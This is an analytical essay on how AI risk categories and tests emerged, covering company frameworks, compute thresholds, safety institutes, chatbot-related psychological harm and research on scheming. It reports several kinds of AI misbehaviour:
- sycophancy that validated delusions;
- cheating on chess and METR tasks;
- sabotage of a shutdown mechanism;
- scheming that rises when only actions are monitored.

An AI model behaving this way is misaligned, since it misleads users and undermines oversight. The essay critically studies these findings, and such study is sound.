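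The upper levels were much harder to measure. In 2023, a model reached the high level if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and the critical level if its content could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. No ordinary experiment could show that a model had reached either level. OpenAI could have rewritten these levels, as it did for cybersecurity and AI research, but it removed the persuasion category instead.

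Andrew Maynard, who studies the governance of new technologies, makes a broader criticism in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters that determine which risks companies keep: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls a risk that these filters exclude an "orphan risk". In his view, OpenAI left persuasion without published thresholds, responses agreed in advance or a public record of how the company's commitments changed when it moved that risk to its usage policies.

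OpenAI publishes reports on influence operations it has disrupted, and it could argue that these show actual misuse, which a laboratory test cannot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. That is plausible for propaganda campaigns, where the number of accounts and the reaction of real audiences matter. It is less convincing for a private conversation in which a model talks someone into a harmful decision, because the damage may be done before anyone notices a pattern. Companies could use both methods, and choosing monitoring does not justify having no threshold for what it finds.

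### The four risks in European law

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers the four systemic risks that the EU's code of practice has required signatories to assess since July 2025: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This brought manipulation back into OpenAI's frameworks a year after the company had removed persuasion. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown and attributes the change to regulators.

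The pressure to address manipulation came from Europe. California's law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model without human oversight, and escape from human control, but not manipulation. OpenAI's new document combines European and California law, and defines loss of control partly through California's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

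The European list closely resembles OpenAI's original one. Both include CBRN, and OpenAI's cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy correspond to the European cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's list may have influenced the European drafters, but both lists also resemble the one that Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, which included cyber offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, so a shared source would explain the similarity just as well. The European list's four primary categories were soon used in another *Safety and Security Framework*, which is dated August 2025 and hosted by METR.

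The first draft, in November 2024, also listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a list that companies only had to consider. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest at the treatment of risks to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary.

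Both sides could appeal to the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which supports a short list that leaves out discrimination, since small, outdated models can discriminate too. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights and harm from a model's reach. If thousands of employers use the same model to assess job applicants, one bias could affect far more people than the prejudice of any single employer. The final code is a partial compromise. Signatories must always assess the four named risks and must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over the risks they have to identify themselves.

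Naming a risk does not guarantee a test for it either. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of capability for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of publishing no tier in any category for the three major models it had released since May. California's law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

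The accusation is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI published a cybersecurity rating for Astra, and the critical level of its older framework has nearly the same wording as tier 3 of the new one, so readers can work out the missing tier. There was no tier to assign for manipulation. The accusation is strongest for loss of control, because OpenAI had written tiers for it but the older framework has no category of that name. That framework covers parts of the risk under self-improvement, replication and undermining safeguards, but readers cannot convert these into a tier.

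### Computing-power thresholds

Some laws apply only to models whose training used more than a stated amount of computing. A common estimate of that amount is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that process each piece of text, and *D* is the number of such pieces, called tokens, in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to adjust the model afterwards.

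The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government above a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶. Some well-known models fall between the two thresholds.

| Model | *N* | *D* | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
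|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

DeepSeek reported that its model outperformed Meta's on most of the benchmarks it used, using less than a tenth of the computing power. Developers' own comparisons deserve some caution, but a difference this large makes it hard to treat computing power as a precise measure of capability.

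Reaching a given capability also takes less computing over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would require about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later (36 months contain 4.5 halvings, and 2^4.5 is about 23), which is below even the European threshold. The paper's range of five to 14 months per halving gives between 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, so the trend for dangerous skills could be different.

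In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable to support a fixed threshold. Developers can also improve a trained model by having it reason longer before answering, which doesn't increase its training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend a more modest use of thresholds. More compute generally produces more capable models, and developers can estimate it before training, when they can't yet test capabilities. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. The objections to compute thresholds are much weaker against this use, but a capable model below the threshold would still not be examined more closely.

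The executive order introduced the American figure, 10²⁶, as a provisional value to apply until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. The figure outlasted the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California then used the same number in its law of September 2025, as did New York in its RAISE Act. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

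A new legislature had several reasons to choose another number, but keeping the familiar one avoided a technical dispute and helped developers who had already planned around it. Path dependence requires this kind of self-reinforcement. There is little evidence that a particular description of the danger kept the number in place, since it stayed the same when the decision passed from a president concerned about catastrophic risks to state legislatures with their own priorities.

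Both laws can still change. The European Commission can amend the threshold and can classify models trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk, and providers can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027. OpenAI has moved away from using computing power as a trigger in its voluntary framework. In 2023 it promised new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, but the 2025 version instead covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold.

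### The renamed safety institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. If descriptions affect what evaluators test, the institutes' work should have changed after the renaming.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute's early findings in February 2024 had included examples of biased output. But its results for five language models that May, nine months before the name change, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards, and did not cover bias.

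After the renaming, the institute published the self-replication test RepliBench and continued to work on cyberattacks, biology and safeguards. Its researchers also contributed to a study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 discussed people's use of AI for emotional support. Neither subject is obviously part of "security". Some of this work had presumably begun under the old name, so the renaming may still change the institute's priorities over time. So far, the new name seems to have mostly confirmed the priorities it already had.

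The American change was greater. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to focus on demonstrable risks to national security and to assess foreign systems. Before that, it and its British counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development. In January 2025 it had published work on attacks that hide malicious instructions in an AI agent's data. Its most prominent report after the renaming, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The centre found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on the American models. It also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives.

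Here the institute kept an old type of test but changed which models it tested and added a politically distinctive measure. The new name probably did not cause these changes by itself, because the administration that chose it had also taken over the institute and set new priorities. Britain is the better comparison because it had the same government before and after its institute was renamed. The published work changed less there.

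### Who chooses the risks

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to the public. In older safety-critical fields, a risk threshold is the amount of harm society will tolerate. Aviation engineers, for instance, aim for fewer than one catastrophic system failure per billion flight hours. Khlaaf and West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing such standards with vaguer terms and methods. In their view, talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks has helped justify lower standards, especially for military uses of AI.

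Company frameworks do not set an acceptable probability of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, for example, specifies how severe a harm must be and which capabilities could lead to it, but not what probability of thousands of deaths it would accept. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, company leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the last two conditions.

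Developers can reply that aviation standards rest on long experience of failures, whereas nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted epidemics or models that escape control. An exact probability could give a false impression of knowledge. Khlaaf and West's criticism still partly holds, because uncertainty about a probability doesn't justify letting a company decide how much uncertainty the public must accept. California has begun to set public thresholds, at 50 deaths and a billion dollars, which are far below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. These thresholds also specify severity without an acceptable probability.

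OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, which would fit Maynard's filter of competitive cost. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model rated high for persuasion until safeguards lowered the rating, and companies sell chatbots that people find engaging and convincing. OpenAI therefore has an interest in having no persuasion threshold, but this does not show that the interest decided the matter. Google DeepMind has a similar commercial interest and still added such a threshold.

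That contrast is also the best available test of whether first descriptions determine later categories. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its original list after 16 months, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own, also after 16 months. Both companies moved away from their original descriptions, so those descriptions did not determine the later lists. The hazard alone did not determine them either, because the companies faced roughly the same hazard and made opposite decisions within half a year.

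Biological weapons and cyberattacks lasted as categories in most of these documents. Both gained specialists and tests from early attention, but both also had clear routes to severe harm, and by 2026 the cyber danger had become much more concrete. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of path dependence. Smaller choices provide better evidence. OpenAI copied its threshold for helping novices almost word for word from its 2025 framework into its 2026 legal document, and two states adopted a number that a federal order had introduced as temporary.

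## Rival descriptions of psychological harm from chatbots

Harm to one person from months of conversation with a chatbot falls far below what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as severe. In 2025, reports of users who had become delusional, dependent or suicidal drew wide attention, and people described the problem in at least four ways.

| Description | Who put it forward | Test or check that followed | What it misses |
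|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by the model (sycophancy) | Anthropic researchers in 2022; OpenAI applied it to GPT-4o in April 2025 | How often a single reply wrongly agrees with the user | Effects of repeated agreement on the user |
| "AI psychosis" | A Danish psychiatrist raised the concern in August 2023; Reddit users and the press spread it in spring 2025 | Share of conversations with signs of mental crisis; scripted delusional users | Whether the chatbot caused the symptoms |
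| Emotional dependence | Computer scientists, from the 1970s at the latest; OpenAI made it a standard test in October 2025 | Questionnaires and signs of attachment in messages | How the same person would fare without the chatbot |
| Danger to children | Parents and their lawyers, most prominently in a lawsuit of October 2024 | Age checks and parental controls | Harm to adults |

These descriptions overlap. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists three main themes in reported delusions: spiritual missions, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes the chatbot shares. The third could count as psychosis in one test and as emotional dependence in another.

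### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a typical test, researchers ask a factual question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, or challenge a correct answer with "are you sure?", and count how often the model abandons the correct answer. These tests are easy to score because each question has a correct answer, but they are less useful for personal advice, which often has no single correct answer. A single reply also doesn't show how often the model has already endorsed the same belief.

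On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. It thought several changes had together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

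Automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

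Describing sycophancy as a risk was not enough to make OpenAI test for it before release. By April 2025, the problem had a name and published tests, OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. But the company added a release test only after its GPT-4o update had failed publicly. Its view of safety as protection against malicious users may have contributed to the delay, but so may the simpler commercial fact that users liked the model.

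The name "sycophancy" may have influenced which test came first. OpenAI's May 2025 post mentioned both sycophancy and emotional reliance. The company promised sycophancy tests that month but did not make emotional reliance a standard safety test until October. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how interactions "evolve over time". A test of agreement in single replies would catch a model like the withdrawn GPT‑4o update, but it would not correct the lack of attention to how interactions change over time.

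### "AI psychosis"

At about the same time, a teacher wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT was talking to her partner "as if he is the next messiah". Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update* relays Rolling Stone's account of the thread, in which others told similar stories about relatives. By 20 May, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had added *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) to its incident monitor. The faulty update had been in use for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. But within a month, people had described problems with the same chatbot both as a fault in its training and as an illness in its users.

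Concern about this harm predated the cases. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes how the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard tried ChatGPT, had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, and wrote an editorial about this in August 2023. About two years later, *The Psychogenic Machine* (September 2025) tested models with simulated users whose delusions grew during a conversation. Some models firmly refused to play along and urged the user to call for help, but all did badly when a user disguised plans for a cult as questions about starting a retreat. Even then, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found mostly theoretical work on AI psychosis, with six conceptual articles and one that tested models.

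Psychiatrists and psychologists have disputed what the term "AI psychosis" implies. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses it only as a descriptive label, without claiming causation. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) points out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions, but adds that a chatbot's agreeableness may reinforce such thinking. If new media always turn up in delusions, counting delusions about chatbots reveals little, and researchers need to find out whether similar patients who don't use chatbots recover sooner.

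### OpenAI's figures and the newest hospital data

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how common these problems are, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| What OpenAI counted | Weekly users | People | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
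| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that its detection system produces false alarms, which matter a great deal when the events are rare. Suppose that 0.05 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80 percent of them but also flags 3 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.07 percent of all users, and about 43 percent of those would be false alarms. If the true share were 0.1 percent, a system that caught 70 percent of cases with no false alarms would also report 0.07 percent. Even the true share would not show whether ChatGPT had made anyone ill, since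 people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot as they would to a search engine.

OpenAI also reported that, in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 percent for the previous version of GPT-5 to 92 percent for the new one. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies, and they agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of their ratings. The two results don't contradict each other because they have different baselines, but a reader who saw only the first would expect a much bigger change. Both tests measured whether replies matched a description of good behaviour, not what happened to users afterwards.

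*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest figures, drawn from the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 28 patients (0.013 percent) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. These judgements suggest that the popular phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" describes a minority of cases.

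Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users or messages in current traffic. The hospital figure also depends on whether clinicians asked about chatbots and recorded the answer. Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain this, but so could the growth in chatbot use or the term "AI psychosis", which gave clinicians a reason to ask. The researchers draw no causal conclusion.

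### Measuring emotional dependence

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote about people who became attached to his simple chatbot ELIZA. OpenAI's tests look for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Heavy chatbot use is hard to interpret, however, because loneliness may be causing it.

Randomised trials can partly overcome this problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different types of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so poor well-being may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. In a second, three-week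 experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated conversations with a sycophantic model affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. That result connects sycophancy with dependence, which companies had tested separately. Other research has found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness, so more use is not in itself evidence of harm.

### What regulators and courts took up

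The description of chatbots as a danger to children had the most influence on American oversight. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot from Character.AI, and his mother sued that October. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and told him about methods.

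Two weeks later, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC did not prescribe a test.

California's companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025, combines several descriptions of psychological harm. It covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, which reflects a concern about dependence, but most of its duties address other risks. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted reward techniques that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators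 removed that provision. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that many users were in distress or that the operator was good at detecting distress.

China's regulators focused on dependence. Their draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, would have required providers to assess how dependent users had become, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. The draft also had special protections for minors and elderly people. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom human-like agents as that date approached.

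The courts have mostly handled these cases as product defect claims. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed product liability claims over Setzer's death to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled on undisclosed terms, according to *Исследование* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. As a result, no court decided which tests a careful company would have run. Dozens of other suits followed against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had coordinated several ChatGPT cases into a single proceeding in California. A product liability case can bring months of one person's messages into evidence, a history that tests of single replies don't examine.

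Companies responded to concern about children with age limits and parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. These measures restrict who can use a chatbot or what it will discuss with them, but they don't show how it affects the people who are allowed to use it. Half of the 28 patients in Bergson and colleagues' study were over 27. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers test their systems against an imagined typical adult and neglect the young and the old. They identify five sources of vulnerability, such as difficulty ending an interaction or understanding what a chatbot is, and consider four of them elevated after age 65. They inferred this from earlier research and did not measure it, but it suggests that an age check at 18 may fail to protect a group at considerable risk.

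### The case for testing whole histories

All four descriptions concern harm that may build up over many conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu give the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each time, the assistant might acknowledge the person's distress and offer a plausible interpretation, while its answers together make other explanations harder to consider. They argue that organisations neglect such harm because no single reply stands out, users' own circumstances also contribute, and measuring change takes longer than scoring an answer. In their view, finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use.

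Even if problems do not build up over a conversation, the meaning of a reliability figure depends on whether it counts whole conversations or single replies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. If 95 percent referred to whole conversations, one in 20 would fail. If it referred to single replies, and failures were independent, about 92 percent of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

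In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the same history of 30 daily messages, which they wrote for an imaginary user. The user is isolated and short of sleep, and he gradually slides into psychosis, with the AI itself becoming part of his delusions. Four trained psychology students rated how each model understood his condition.

Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never recognised the crisis. Six recognised it only after day 20. The three Claude 4.5 models recognised it between days 3 and 6, and on most days advised the user to take a break from talking to them. DeepSeek-V3 recommended professional help only on day 3. A test using only the day 3 message would have scored its answer as safe.

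OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the crisis on day 7 and settled on that view by day 21, but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure. OpenAI might disagree, because the sample reply it published in October 2025 for a user with delusions recommends professional help but also offers to keep talking. Someone who describes the danger as dependence will see that offer as part of the problem, while someone worried about suicide may fear that ending the conversation would leave a person in crisis alone. The researchers also criticise the earliest response, from Claude Haiku 4.5 on day 3, as premature. Their raters initially agreed so little about which replies recommended disengagement that the team had to write a stricter definition and code the replies again.

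A scripted history also has serious limits as evidence of harm. The imaginary user sent the same next message whatever the model had answered, so no reply could improve or worsen his condition. Each model went through the script only once. Li, Jiang and Liu, who favour testing histories, accept that, in general, simulated distress or dependence does not establish that either occurs in people. Such a test can show that a model keeps endorsing a delusion, but establishing that this harms people requires studies of people.

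*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of real conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. But the researchers studied people who were already delusional, and without similar users who stayed well to compare them with, nobody can tell how much the chatbots' replies contributed to their delusions. Monitoring chat histories also means keeping very private information.

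A company can use simulated histories before harm is proven, because changing a model's replies poses little risk to users. *AI Psychosis* (2026) scored delusion-related language during conversations and found that adapting the AI's replies to the user's current score substantially reduced its build-up. By February 2026, OpenAI had also developed evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. A ban or a finding of liability needs stronger evidence, because it could take away a service that helps some people.

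### Whether names or deaths produced the tests

Sycophancy had a name about two and a half years before OpenAI adopted a release test for it, and Østergaard described the danger of delusions two years before the first tests for it appeared. These delays suggest that describing a risk is not enough to produce a test. In each case, developers or researchers acted after public reports of harm. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it reported its new long-conversation test two months later.

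Deaths and lawsuits explain when OpenAI expanded its standard tests better than they explain what it added. The best-known suits concerned suicide, which the tests already covered. If these suits had been the only influence, the company could have just improved its suicide tests, but it also added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. The descriptions of harm in circulation probably influenced these additions. The hazard itself could have done so too, since OpenAI says it chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common and severe emergencies, and clinicians agreed with the choice.

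Differences between American and Chinese regulation also suggest, but do not establish, that descriptions matter. Officials in both countries faced much the same technology, but American officials concentrated on children, while Chinese officials also required attention to dependence among adults. However, the American measures followed the deaths of teenagers, and China already had rules against excessive gaming, so each government may have been influenced more by its own cases and past practice than by anyone's choice of words. Overall, the chatbot case gives moderate support to the claim that descriptions influence which tests an organisation adds once an incident has forced it to act. It gives little support to the claim that descriptions determine whether the organisation acts.

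## Rival descriptions of AI agents that exceeded their instructions

Researchers were arguing about how to describe misbehaving AI agents before the serious incidents of 2026. The most disputed word was "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues concluded that five leading models could recognise scheming as a viable strategy and would readily engage in it. The word matters for testing because it includes a claim about why a system acted. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, an investigator can record the loss without knowing the reason, but can't call it scheming until she has ruled out a mistake.

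### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers reported feats such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Until then, researchers had not tested the simpler explanation that apes signed more or less at random until they got a treat.

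Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 claimed to be blind to persuade a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Later accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Another fault is the lack of controls. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of chess games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because they might be meant to confuse the opponent. Without a comparison, researchers can't tell whether such a move was a deliberate trick or a mistake.

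Many studies also fail to state a null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that the evidence would have to rule out. In an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did so, as one would expect if they were simply following instructions. The last fault is over-attribution, or describing behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires that the experiment has not established. Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing a menacing story with a harmless one. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver between them. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down faces a similar conflict, but people interpret its wavering as resistance.

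They do not conclude that AI systems can't scheme. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

Researchers who run these experiments have accepted much of the criticism, but they reply that the need for controls depends on the purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model misbehaves unasked, since nearly any model will misbehave if told to. A red team trying to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules needs only one real counterexample. This is a fair defence of red-teaming, although a regulator cannot infer from a single counterexample how common the behaviour is.

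They also defend the use of words such as "believe" and "want". Any definition of deception refers to what the deceiver believes, and if a model is playing a character, the character's goals may be the best way to predict what the model will do next. Summerfield and colleagues answer that an actor who plays a gangster on stage does not become one. But an AI agent may have access to a company's network while playing its part, so it can do real damage even without a real intention to do so.

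### Better-controlled experiments

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the criticism to research on any AI failure that people describe in human terms. In one well-known experiment, models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through a task, and the experimenters linked this behaviour to self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

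Gupta and colleagues also tested how much a misalignment rate depends on how researchers score the answers. They studied "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. They rescored the same answers with different AI judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They then trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 percent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A 6 percent rate after training on harmful data might therefore reflect little more than the effect of unusual training. The comparison used only one small model, so the baseline for larger models could differ.

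*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides many of the missing comparisons. It uses 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task that it should be able to complete honestly. The scenarios separately vary whether the agent also has a long-term goal, whether it is under pressure, how many hints it receives about pursuing the goal, and what it is told about monitoring. Across five models, adding a long-term goal increased scheming most, though some scheming occurred even without a goal, pressure, hints or monitoring. Several models schemed more when told that people were monitoring their actions but not their reasoning.

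These comparisons are more informative than the overall rates, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during development. Human raters gave the scenarios an average solvability score of 2.70 out of 4, so completing them honestly may sometimes have been difficult. The experiment also does not fully answer Summerfield and colleagues' objection about instructions, because an agent that pursues a long-term goal stated in its prompt is partly doing what it was told. Ruan and colleagues classify scenarios with explicit goals as tests of capability, yet they call such goals the strongest driver of the propensity to scheme. The cases without a goal or hints are better evidence of what models do without being asked.

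Reports from ordinary use avoid artificial scenarios but make the causes of an agent's behavior harder to establish. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public sources, instructs its AI classifier to assume an ordinary error when the explanation is uncertain. This keeps such errors from inflating the count, but it will also exclude some real scheming. The opposite default would produce a higher count from the same reports.

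### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had to decide how to count cheating before it could say how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR reports a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In its usual set-up, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon.

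| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The estimate depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure (4 of 10), 57 percent if those attempts are discarded (4 of 7) and 70 percent if cheating counts as success (7 of 10). Its time horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. In METR's case, discarding the attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

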